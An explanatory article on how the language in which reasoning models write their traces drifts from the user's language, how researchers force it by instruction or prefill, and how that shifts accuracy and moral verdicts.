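# The language AI models reason in and its effect on their moral and legal verdicts

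## The languages involved when a model gives a verdict

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some people ask these models for moral or legal verdicts, such as who behaved badly in a family quarrel or whether a contract clause breaks the law. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary prose before they answer, and not always in the user's language. For example, a model may reason in English about a question asked in Thai, then answer in Thai. Researchers have started to test whether the language of the reasoning affects the conclusion. Some evidence suggests that it does on moral questions, though much of that evidence covers only English and Chinese. The experiments are also easy to misread without a few distinctions.

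### Prompt, trace and answer

Software cuts the prompt, the text a user sends to a model, into tokens. These are short strings of characters, such as a whole common word, a fragment of a rare one or a single Chinese character. The model then writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023). The software picks one and adds it to the text that the model uses to compute the next step. Everything the model has written therefore helps determine what it writes next, so any reasoning it writes before its answer can affect that answer.

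A reasoning model is a language model whose developers trained it to write out its working at length before it answers. The working is the reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought, and the text after it is the final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace divides 1071 by 462, then 462 by the remainder, 147, then 147 by 21, which leaves no remainder. The final answer sets out the same method more neatly. Traces on hard problems run much longer. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

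Users of these commercial models cannot read the trace itself. OpenAI withholds the raw text and offers a summary. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. A summary may not be in the same language as the trace, so users cannot reliably tell from it which language the model reasoned in. Models that print the whole trace, as many with downloadable weights do, are easier to study.

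### Verdicts without an answer key

A normative verdict is a judgment about whether an act is right or lawful, or whether someone has broken a rule. Testers mark it differently from the answer to a math problem. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21 in every language, so if a model gets 21 when it reasons in English and 27 when it reasons in Chinese, the second answer is a mistake. A tester can count such mistakes and report the loss of accuracy.

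Moral dilemmas usually have no established answers against which to score a model's verdicts. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Readers blamed the poster in 53.6% of the cases. The paper uses the votes only as a point of comparison, not as correct answers, because the voters are whoever chose to comment rather than a sample of any population. A model that blames the poster less often than the readers did is more lenient than that forum, but not necessarily mistaken.

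Without an answer key, one can still measure how verdicts change between conditions. A verdict flip is a single case on which the model's verdict differs between two conditions. The net shift is the change in the overall percentage of "wrong" verdicts, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If a model judges 100 dilemmas twice, and 10 verdicts change from "wrong" to "not wrong" while 10 others change the opposite way, the net shift is zero even though 20 verdicts flipped. A large net shift suggests a change in severity, meaning how readily the model condemns overall.

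Even without an answer key, a flip shows that at least one of the model's two answers to the same facts is mistaken, unless the right answer depends on the language or culture of the person asking. Which answer to trust is still unknown. Legal verdicts can be partly checked, since a statute or court ruling can supply a key for the clear cases, but lawyers disagree about the rest.

### Four languages

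The input language is the language of the question, dilemma or case that the user or experimenter gives the model. The reasoning language is the language of the model's reasoning trace. The answer language is the language of the final answer and any accompanying explanation.

The languages of the question, the reasoning and the answer can differ. In *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of models on medical questions in several languages, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B reasoned mostly in Japanese about Japanese questions, but all seven of its visible traces on Thai questions were mostly in English. Seven traces is a very small sample, but it is enough to show that a model doesn't always reason in the language of the question. The answer can also be in a different language from the reasoning. In an older guide for developers, Anthropic advised that Claude's extended thinking works best in English,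 while the final output can be in any language the model supports.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the input language is the language of the dilemma alone, because the task instructions are identical in every condition. A separate sentence tells the model that it is a native speaker of English or Chinese and must do all its reasoning and writing in that language. The reasoning and answer languages therefore always change together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. This probably matters little for the verdict, because the model must give a one-letter judgment before it writes its explanation.

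The fourth language, if it exists, is the one the model uses internally, which researchers call the latent language. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, an output step turns the hidden state h into probabilities by computing softmax(Uh), where U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary and softmax rescales the scores so that they are positive and sum to one. The logit lens applies this output step to the hidden state of a middle layer, which shows the token the model would produce if it stopped there. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama 2 with prompts that call for the Chinese translation of a French word. For *fleur*, the last layer correctly gives 花, but the middle layers give "flower", although the prompt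 contains no English. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, nothing legible appears in the first 40, English leads from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese leads in the last ten. The obvious explanation is that English made up 89.7% of the training text.

Wendler and colleagues describe the model's inner medium as concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than as English that is translated at the end. They do so because much of the hidden state in the middle layers points in directions that have no bearing on the next token. How much English appears also depends on how the hidden states are read. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same hidden states in three ways: with the plain logit lens, with a version that learns a correction for each layer, and with a statistical model of where each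 language's hidden states tend to lie. The plain logit lens leaned most towards English, and the other two favoured the language of the task. Nobody has a ground truth that would show which method is right.

Interventions give somewhat firmer evidence because they change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. In a 34-layer Gemma model from Google, a state copied from a translation into English switched the output to English from about layers 15 and 16, even when the state came from an unrelated sentence. The content of the sentence began to carry over at layer 17. A particular target language other than English was settled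 only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order. These models therefore seem to have some early lean towards English, but the tasks were translation and reading comprehension, without long reasoning traces or moral questions.

Reasoning models produce a written trace, but they also do hidden computation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports an experiment that cut traces short on mathematics problems in 11 languages. Models could often give the correct answer before the written steps were complete, more so in languages with plenty of training text and less so on harder problems. Their internal predictions developed similarly across languages, in a pattern close to the English one. The hidden computation behind a Chinese trace may therefore not be specific to Chinese.

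An experimenter can set three of the four languages. Translating the dilemma sets the input language, and an instruction sets the answer language. An instruction can also set the reasoning language, but less reliably. Li and colleagues told their models to reason in Chinese, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not produce Chinese traces. A more reliable method is to write the opening words of the trace in the desired language. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". Researchers can only infer the fourth language, the latent language, and their methods give conflicting results. Li and colleagues therefore define the reasoning language as the language of the trace and make no claim about the hidden computation.

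### The paternity test

Li and colleagues introduce their problem with a dilemma. A young man's girlfriend of only six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant, and his wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. A model that judges the case in English condemns the parents' ultimatum, but the same model supports the parents when it judges a Chinese translation.

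A thoughtful person might reach either verdict. The parents hold all the power over a woman in a weak position, and their condition is humiliating. But they are also being asked to commit family money on the strength of a short relationship. Li and colleagues interpret the English verdict as giving more weight to equality and the Chinese one as giving more weight to loyalty, in particular to protecting the family line. No answer key can settle which verdict is right, but there is still the plainer question of what caused the flip.

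Li and colleagues label each condition with the input language followed by the reasoning language. In the matched conditions, the model reasons in English about an English dilemma (EN/EN) or in Chinese about a Chinese dilemma (CN/CN). In the mismatched conditions, it reasons in Chinese about an English dilemma (EN/CN) or in English about a Chinese dilemma (CN/EN).

The paternity result compares EN/EN with CN/CN, which differ in both the prompt language and the reasoning language. The prompt language may have caused the difference, since the Chinese words for "girlfriend", "support" or "addict" may carry other associations, or the translation may have altered the tone. Or the model may have understood the situation the same way both times, and reasoning in Chinese then drew on what Chinese-language text tends to contain about parents, lineage and obligation. Chinese in either place may also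 be enough to change the verdict, or both may be needed. Each of these explanations predicts a different pattern across the four conditions.

| What decides the verdict | EN/EN | EN/CN | CN/EN | CN/CN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input language | condemns | condemns | supports | supports |
| The reasoning language | condemns | supports | condemns | supports |
| Either one being Chinese is enough | condemns | supports | supports | supports |
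| Both must be Chinese | condemns | condemns | condemns | supports |

The outer columns, which show the matched conditions, are the same in every row. The English and Chinese verdicts come only from those conditions, so they fit all four accounts equally well, and testing more dilemmas in the same way would not help. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, had earlier put the 847 Reddit posts to five models and found that translating the posts changed the verdicts. A comparison of that kind can establish how often verdicts change, but not which account explains the changes. The accounts differ only in the two middle columns, which is why the 2026 experiment runs all four conditions. In the paternity case, the verdict followed the reasoning language.

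If verdicts differ because of how the model reads the prompt, the remedy lies in translation or in how well the model understands Chinese. If they differ because of its reasoning language, a company could change its chatbot's moral verdicts with one line telling it which language to reason in, and users who see only the final answer would have no way to notice.

The language labels can also be wrong. A researcher who translates a dilemma into Chinese and labels the result CN/CN assumes that the reasoning trace was in Chinese. If the model reasoned in English, as HuatuoGPT-o1-72B did with Thai questions, the condition was CN/EN, and comparing it with EN/EN measured only the effect of the input language.

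## Which language models reason in when nobody tells them

Language drift occurs when a model reasons in a language other than that of the input without being told to, such as reasoning in English about a Thai question. Drift is common in reasoning models, and the languages it affects vary considerably between models. Most measurements come from mathematics and logic puzzles, so they are a better guide to how a model handles an algebra problem in Spanish than a family dispute in Spanish.

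### How often models leave the input language

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolyMath*, measured drift from the input language on 500 mathematics problems, each in 18 languages, at four levels from school arithmetic to olympiad and research questions. GPT-4o drafted the translations and language experts corrected them. The team ran a language-detection program on each trace and, separately, on each final answer. A trace counted as consistent only if the program found no language in it but the input language. Three reasoning models kept to the input language in only about 35% to 43% of their traces, while chat models that write no long trace scored 97% or more on the same test.

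The results behind that average are split. The table gives the percentage of traces wholly in the input language when the prompt contained no instruction about language. QwQ-32B comes from Alibaba and DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Anthropic.

| Input language | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
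| Chinese | 90.6 | 90.2 | 36.2 |
| Russian | 98.8 | 95.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic | 87.2 | 99.8 | 10.4 |
| Japanese | 91.8 | 87.0 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| French | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Bengali | 8.2 | 36.0 | 2.4 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

When models didn't reason in the language of the problem, they usually reasoned in English. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in English on every Spanish problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 55.6% of the Chinese problems, so labelling all those results CN/CN (Chinese problem, Chinese reasoning) would be wrong for most of them.

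A shortage of training text may explain why models fall back on English when the user writes in Swahili, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The two Chinese models never reason in Spanish or French when prompted in those languages, yet they keep to Arabic and Russian. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does nearly the reverse. I would not guess a model's reasoning language from the input language alone, and we can infer little about one model's drift from another's.

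Models sometimes switch languages in their answers too. Without instructions on which language to use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered in the input language about 95% of the time, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-R1 and 43% for QwQ-32B. A Spanish speaker would usually get a Spanish answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whatever language it reasoned in, but would notice DeepSeek-R1 switching to English.

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied a wider sample of about 7,000 traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages from seven datasets. They defined each trace's dominant language as the one with the most tokens. English dominated for most non-English prompts, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often drew traces that mixed the prompt language with a larger share of Chinese, although the three languages are unrelated and use different scripts. This contrasts with DeepSeek-R1's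 nearly perfect record on Arabic mathematics, most likely because the studies used different models and tasks. Lin and Jurgens also contrast their result with that of Winata and colleagues, who tested nine open models on factual questions and found traces consistently in English.

### Measuring a mixture

A model may drift into another language for only part of its reasoning. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked in English how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that the least common multiple is 60, switches to Chinese to look for multiples of 60 up to 100, and returns to English to conclude that there is only one.

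To study such traces they split each one into lines, ran a language detector on every line, and set aside as unknown any line on which the detector's confidence fell below 0.5. The shares of the languages, averaged over a set of traces, form a distribution. Its entropy is the measure of mixing:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of language i. If 70% of the lines are in English and 30% in Chinese, then with logarithms to base 2, English contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 and Chinese 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.52, so the entropy is about 0.88 bits. A set of traces in one language has an entropy of zero, and an even split between two languages gives one bit. Wang, Lange and colleagues do not state which base they use, so their scores can be compared with one another but not necessarily with figures in bits.

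Because entropy is calculated from averaged shares, it is 0.88 bits both when every trace is 70% English and 30% Chinese and when 70% of the traces are wholly English and the rest wholly Chinese. It also ignores the input language, so a model that reasons entirely in English about every Hindi question has an entropy of zero, although its drift is total. Entropy measures mixing, which is one form of drift, and the consistency score in *PolyMath* measures the other.

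The experiments covered 15 input languages, seven levels of difficulty and 18 school and university subjects. The difficulty levels came from logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what the inhabitants say. The easiest puzzles have two inhabitants, and each level adds one more, up to eight.

Models mixed languages most often when the input was neither English nor Chinese. On English and Chinese puzzles, they mostly reasoned in the puzzle's language. On Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, they brought in English, Chinese or both, and sometimes less obvious languages. A version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs mixed Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese in its traces on Arabic puzzles.

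The models mixed languages more on harder problems. In the same Llama-based model, entropy averaged over the languages was 0.11 for elementary mathematics, 0.32 for high-school mathematics and 0.39 for college mathematics. In Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, it rose from 0.51 to 0.84. Entropy was also higher in science, technology and mathematics subjects than in the humanities and social sciences. The models' accuracy did not differ clearly between these two groups of subjects, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the gap.

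Reported rates of language mixing depend heavily on what counts as mixing. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that an early version of QwQ-32B mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese mathematics prompts, with about seven switches per problem, against 0.6% for English prompts. This can be consistent with the claim that models keep reasoning in Chinese when given Chinese input. The paper's tally counts a long Chinese response with a few English phrases as mixed, but such a response barely changes a measure based on the share of lines in each language.

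The switches also follow patterns. Lin and Jurgens found that models often switch languages to translate part of the prompt into a language with more training text, or to quote the prompt in its original language while they reason in another. The study of QwQ-32B describes the model changing language altogether after it runs into difficulty or recognises an error.

### Does drift help models get the right answer?

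Wang, Zhang and colleagues noticed that some reasoning models scored better in the languages they stayed in least consistently. For each model and difficulty level, they computed the correlation across languages between consistency and accuracy. A correlation of −1 means that accuracy falls in a straight line as consistency rises, and zero means no linear relation. On the second-hardest level, the correlation for the reasoning traces was −0.75 for QwQ-32B and −0.67 for DeepSeek-R1.

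The correlation can't establish that reasoning in English makes these models more accurate, because each data point is a whole language, and languages differ in many ways besides the model's reasoning language. On a score that weights hard problems more heavily, DeepSeek-R1 got 50.9 on Spanish problems, where it never reasoned in Spanish, and 42.3 on Korean problems, where it reasoned in Korean 84% of the time. Reasoning in English may have helped with the Spanish problems, or the model may interpret Spanish questions more accurately and would have beaten its Korean score in any reasoning language.

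The pattern also has exceptions. QwQ-32B had its lowest score in Telugu, a language it rarely reasoned in. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was −0.54 on the second-hardest level and +0.48 on the hardest. With only 18 languages, a few unusual ones can change the correlation substantially. On the easiest problems, the three models' correlations were weak, between −0.03 and 0.30.

A comparison within one language removes some of these doubts. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, ran eight of the *PolyMath* languages through five reasoning models, and told each model in the language of the question to think and answer in that language. This makes the result a measure of language compliance, the share of traces in the requested language, and any drift in it happened against instructions. They describe four patterns:

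- Compliance stays high at every level, as with English problems and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, even as accuracy falls from 94% to 14%.
- Compliance is absent from the start, as with Arabic problems and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an Alibaba model that never reasoned in Arabic.
- Compliance slips gradually, as with Russian problems and a small DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, where it fell from 97.1% to 86.7%.
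- Compliance collapses between one level and the next.

Accuracy sometimes rose when compliance collapsed. On Bengali problems, the small DeepSeek model's compliance fell from 97.9% on the easiest level to 1.6% on the next, while its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though the second level is harder. On Swahili problems, compliance fell from 89.9% to 1.9% and accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems because it has switched to its dominant language.

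This is better evidence than the correlation across languages, but the problems themselves also change between the two levels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that ordinary language makes up 97.4% of the text in the easiest problems, which are mostly word problems, and only 43.5% at the next level, where the rest is formulas. A model with poor Swahili may find a Swahili word problem harder to understand than an equation that looks the same in every language. The formulas could also make it switch out of Swahili. Separating these explanations requires holding the question fixed and changing only the reasoning language. Experiments that force the language do this, and they often find a gain from English for languages in which the model is weak.

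### Where drift comes from

The usual first explanation for models' tendency to reason in English is that their training data is mostly English. Llama 2, for example, was trained mostly on English text, so it has seen far more worked arguments in English than in Hindi. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers some support. In one experiment, researchers translated reasoning traces that models had written in Swahili or Telugu into English and inserted them into runs on the same questions in other languages. The models usually reached the right answer more often with the translated traces than with the originals. The paper suggests that the English bias may come from both the original training text and later instruction training.

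Wang, Lange and colleagues looked for the same bias inside the Llama-based DeepSeek model by applying the logit lens while the model worked on Hindi puzzles. Latin script dominated the middle layers, and Hindi's Devanagari script appeared only in the final ones. As the puzzles became harder, the Latin share rose both inside the model and in the written trace, with a correlation of 0.89. I give this less weight than they do because Bayazit and colleagues showed that the plain logit lens is biased towards English, and because any two quantities that rise steadily over seven levels of difficulty will be highly correlated.

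Training text alone can't account for drift, because chat models without long traces learned from similar text and almost always reply in the user's language. Something in the training of reasoning models must add to the bias, and the obvious candidate is reinforcement learning. In this stage a model attempts many problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the kinds of trace that led to correct answers more likely. If the program checks only the answer, it neither rewards nor penalizes the language of the trace.

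An invented example shows how a small preference could grow. Suppose a model reasons in English on 20% of its attempts at Hindi problems and in Hindi on the rest. Its English traces reach the right answer 60% of the time and its Hindi traces 40%. Out of 100 attempts, 12 in English and 32 in Hindi succeed. If training makes the model imitate its successes, English will account for 12 of 44 traces in the next round, or 27%. Each further round multiplies the odds of English by 60/40, or 1.5. English passes one half after four rounds and 90% after nine, although no developer chose it. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also push the model toward whichever language succeeds more often.

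The same mechanism would favour Chinese in a model trained largely on Chinese reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make a similar guess, that these models learned to reason at length mostly in English and Chinese. Wang, Lange and colleagues also point to rewards that concern only the final answer, but say they did not trace language mixing to its origins in training.

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, was associated with more language mixing. On the logic puzzles, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had an average entropy of 0.07, and the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 0.23. Two Qwen models showed a smaller rise. The increase varied by language. DeepSeek did not publish the mix of languages in the distillation data, so outsiders cannot check whether English and Chinese dominated it.

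### Rewarding a model for staying in one language

Language mixing became widely known in January 2025, when users of OpenAI's o1 reported that it sometimes switched to Chinese partway through reasoning about an English question. They could see only a summary of the reasoning, so they couldn't tell how much of it was in Chinese. Outsiders proposed explanations such as Chinese training data, but they lacked the access to test them.

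DeepSeek released R1 in the same month and was more open about the problem. Its developers added a second reward during reinforcement learning for traces that kept to the target language. They reported that this slightly lowered performance, but accepted the drop because the traces became easier to read. Wang, Lange and colleagues see the drop as a hint that mixing languages helped somewhat. They also cite a contrary result from Xie and colleagues, who found that responses without mixing were more accurate on logic tasks.

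The reward did not tie R1 to the user's language. On French logic puzzles the finished model still had an entropy of 0.48, against 0.02 on English ones, and on French mathematics it did not write a single wholly French trace. Getting traces in a single language is a different goal from getting French traces for French users, because a trace entirely in English meets the first goal. Magistral, from the French company Mistral, and a newer model, MAI-Thinking-1, were also trained with language-consistency rewards. According to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), these rewards were meant to suppress switching rather than to make a model reason in a particular language, which takes separate training of the kind that some developers have tried for Japanese.

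### Moral and legal questions

Mathematics is a poor stand-in for a moral dilemma. A post about a family quarrel contains no formulas, it uses vocabulary that differs between cultures, and no checker can score the verdict. The closest measurement comes from Wang, Lange and colleagues, who compared language mixing across 18 subjects. Moral Disputes, Philosophy and World Religions were all in the group with less mixing. The questions were multiple-choice with a designated correct answer, closer to an ethics exam than to a request for judgment, and none of the 18 subjects was law.

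Less mixing doesn't mean less drift, either, because entropy on Moral Disputes would be low whether models reasoned about all the Hindi ethics questions in Hindi or in English. A comparison of Hindi and English verdicts would miss the effect of the reasoning language only if the models reasoned in English.

Lin and Jurgens include moral reasoning among their domains, but their main results pool the domains and break drift down by prompt language. Li and colleagues used real dilemmas, but they set the reasoning language, so their experiment doesn't measure how often models drift on their own. Two of their models did not follow the request to reason in Chinese, which shows that such instructions can fail on moral dilemmas.

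There is some reason to expect models to drift out of the requested language on dilemmas too. The easiest *PolyMath* problems are almost entirely ordinary prose, as dilemmas are, and QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drifted about as much on them as on the hardest problems. Small distilled models mostly stayed in the requested language on the prose problems. I suspect large reasoning models drift on moral questions in many languages, but their drift rates on mathematics shouldn't be used as estimates. A researcher who can read the traces can easily settle this by running a language detector on every trace and reporting the result next to the verdicts.

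### What outsiders can observe in late 2026

Outsiders often can't check which language the leading commercial models reason in. Wang, Zhang and colleagues could do so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 because they had the text of its reasoning traces. Anthropic and OpenAI now return at most a summary of the trace, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement on newer models. They can still see which language a model answers in, and they can tell it to reason in Chinese and see whether its verdicts change. If the verdicts change, the instruction caused it, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the model reasoned in Chinese.

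The language of a model's final answer reveals little about the language it reasoned in. In the tests by Shafique and Marchisio, the Alibaba model that never reasoned in Arabic also failed to use the requested language in its traces on Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu problems. Yet its final answers were in the requested language at least 90% of the time for all eight languages, even on the hardest problems.

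Researchers can still read full traces from many models with downloadable weights, but they need to check the exact copy they use. People often compress these models by rounding the weights to fewer digits, which saves memory. Shafique and Marchisio found that this rounding changed the reasoning language as well as the accuracy. It lowered the small DeepSeek model's average compliance by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. Two of the three methods raised the average compliance of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open American model, by 2 to 4 points.

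## Forcing the reasoning language and what it costs in accuracy

To measure how the reasoning language affects accuracy, an experimenter has to put the same question to a model several times and change only the language of the trace. Models drift into other languages, so researchers have to force the language, usually with an instruction or a prefill and sometimes by moving a finished trace from one prompt into another. Each method changes something besides the language, and any experiment on moral verdicts that uses the method has the same side effect.

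### Three ways to set the language

The simplest way to make a model reason in a particular language is to ask it to. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by researchers at LMU Munich, tried to make each model reason in the language of the question by adding a sentence in that language to the prompt, such as the German for "Please always think in German." The model can ignore this instruction. The instruction also becomes part of the input, so a Chinese instruction attached to an English dilemma makes the prompt partly Chinese. Its wording may suggest more than a language. Li and colleagues told their models to be native speakers of Chinese, which could lead them to imitate someone with a particular upbringing as well as to use Chinese.

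A prefill instead starts the trace in the desired language. Many open models print a marker where the trace begins, and the experimenter writes a few words after it. If those words are German, the next word is far more likely to be German, and each further German word makes the model more likely to continue in German. Some researchers call this "prompt hacking". It requires writing into the trace, which is easy with downloadable models but generally impossible for outsiders when a company hides the trace.

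The wording of the opening varies between experiments. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used translations of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used phrases closer to each model's own habits, chosen by taking the first five to ten tokens of traces the model had written in a language and finding the most frequent phrase. These included "Okay" for English, 嗯 ("hmm") for Chinese, *Хорошо* ("fine") for Russian, まず ("first") for Japanese and *Primero* ("first") for Spanish.

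These openings may set a style as well as a language. "Okay" and "hmm" sound like someone starting to think aloud, while "first" sounds like the start of a written-out solution. Tam and colleagues counted the steps in which a small Llama-based model checked its own work on English mathematics problems. It averaged 7.3 checks per trace after an English opening, 8.5 after a Chinese one, 5.3 after Russian, 3.6 after Japanese and 0.3 after Spanish. The cause is unclear, because the openings came from the models' own traces and may only reflect how the models already reason in each language. But comparing this model's English and Spanish reasoning also means comparing traces that differ greatly in how much self-checking they contain.

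A stricter variant bans every token that doesn't belong to the chosen language. This removes the need for an opening phrase but shrinks the vocabulary. In the Llama 3 vocabulary, Tam and colleagues found 4,225 tokens for writing Chinese and only 1,410 for Japanese. They report no significant difference in accuracy between banning tokens and prefilling, and the two methods' scores are mostly within a few points of each other. The exception is Japanese problems with Japanese reasoning, where the model scored 42.0% with the ban and 32.6% with the prefill. The prefill also often failed to set the reasoning language when the problem was in English and the opening was Japanese, with about three-quarters of the traces coming out in Chinese.

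In the third method, trace swapping, the experimenter saves the trace a model wrote about a question in one language, pastes it into a prompt that puts the same question in another language, and asks for the final answer straight away. This changes much more than the language, because the pasted trace contains a whole argument and usually its conclusion. Swapping therefore shows how a model uses an existing trace, but not how well it would have reasoned if it had written its own in the trace's language.

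### How often the methods work

The Munich researchers tested eight open models in 15 languages on a multilingual version of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects. They identified the language of each sentence in a reasoning trace and measured language compliance as the share of sentences in the requested language. When the models were only told to reason in Bengali, 0% to 20% of the trace was in Bengali, depending on the model. For Yoruba, the range was 5% to 20%. Most of the rest was in English.

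Prefilling raised these figures to between 81% and 97% for Bengali and between 73% and 97% for Yoruba. It made just as large a difference in some languages with plenty of training text. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B wrote 1% of its sentences in German when told to reason in German, and 89% when its reasoning was prefilled with a German opening. English traces about English questions scored 94% to 97% on the same measure, so the mid-nineties are about the highest scores the detector allows. Even with a prefill, Qwen3-32B wrote only about 40% of its sentences in the requested language for Spanish and Italian, and half for French, so forced traces still have to be checked.

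A model told which language to reason in may instead use one that is neither the requested language nor the language of the question. Qi and colleagues gave hard competition problems to a 32-billion-parameter model, one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1, and told it which language to reason in. When told to reason in French about problems written in French, it reasoned in English 97% of the time. When told to reason in Japanese about problems written in Japanese, it reasoned in Chinese 80% of the time and in Japanese only 9%.

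Compliance also varies between tests of the same model. Qi and colleagues found that the distilled 32B model followed the instruction to reason in Bengali on 98% of Bengali competition problems, while the Munich researchers recorded 17% for the same model and language on exam questions. The two teams worded the instruction differently and used different language detectors, and one labelled whole traces while the other labelled sentences. The type of question may also matter.

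### What forcing costs

Qi and colleagues built a benchmark called XReasoning to measure how much accuracy models lose when forced to reason in a particular language. It contains 370 questions, each in 11 languages. 250 are school mathematics word problems from MGSM. The other 120 are much harder and come from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o mini translated the harder questions. The researchers tested every combination of question and reasoning language, first with an instruction alone and then with a prefill.

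The table gives the averages for the two largest models, the distilled R1 model and Skywork-OR1. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Compliance, instruction | Compliance, prefill | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 32B, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Distilled R1 32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| Distilled R1 32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
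| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |

The prefill reduced each model's correct answers on the competition problems by about a third. The distilled model's accuracy did not fall on the school problems, but this is weak evidence that forcing is harmless on easy questions, because the model already reasoned in the requested language on 94% of them and the prefill had little left to change. The "accuracy, instruction" column is also a strange baseline, because it measures a model that usually ignored the instruction and reasoned in English or Chinese. The fall from 25.5% to 17.0% is therefore roughly the effect of moving the model off its preferred languages, averaged over pairs of question and reasoning languages that mostly don't match, such as a Thai question with Russian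 reasoning.

Qi and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter distilled model a small amount of extra training. They had GPT-4o mini translate DeepSeek-R1's worked mathematics solutions into Japanese, Thai and Telugu, then trained a separate copy of the model for each language on 100 or 250 of the translations. With 100 examples, compliance with instructions rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on all three tests. With 250 examples, the models recovered little of the lost accuracy, and in some cases compliance fell again. This amount of training seems to teach a model which language to write in, but not how to reason well in that language.

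The experiment by Tam and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because both conditions use a prefill. The question stays in its original language, and the prefill opens the trace in either English or that language. The table gives accuracy on 32 of the 57 MMLU subjects, averaged over four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

| Question language | English opening | Opening in the question's language | Difference |
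|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.1 | 80.2 | 2.9 |
| Spanish | 83.8 | 78.7 | 5.1 |
| Korean | 77.6 | 71.2 | 6.4 |
| Japanese | 80.8 | 74.0 | 6.8 |
| Swahili | 48.8 | 35.3 | 13.5 |

The same models scored 83.0% on English questions with English reasoning, so the loss in accuracy can be split between the question language and the reasoning language. A Swahili question lowers accuracy by about 34 points even when the model reasons in English, and reasoning in Swahili lowers it by a further 13.5. For Korean the two losses are about 5 and 6 points. For Chinese the question language causes no loss, and the reasoning language lowers accuracy by about 3 points. Experiments on moral verdicts mostly compare English with Chinese, the pair that, on this evidence, loss of ability should affect least.

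The effect on accuracy varies widely between models. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, the smallest of the four, a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, answered 37.0% of the Swahili problems correctly when it reasoned in English and 3.8% when it reasoned in Swahili. On the Spanish problems, its accuracy fell from 80.2% when it reasoned in English to 46.8% when it reasoned in Spanish, a surprisingly large loss for a language with so much training text. The Spanish opening that suppresses checking may explain part of this loss. QwQ-32B did slightly better reasoning in Spanish (93.2%) than in English (92.2%).

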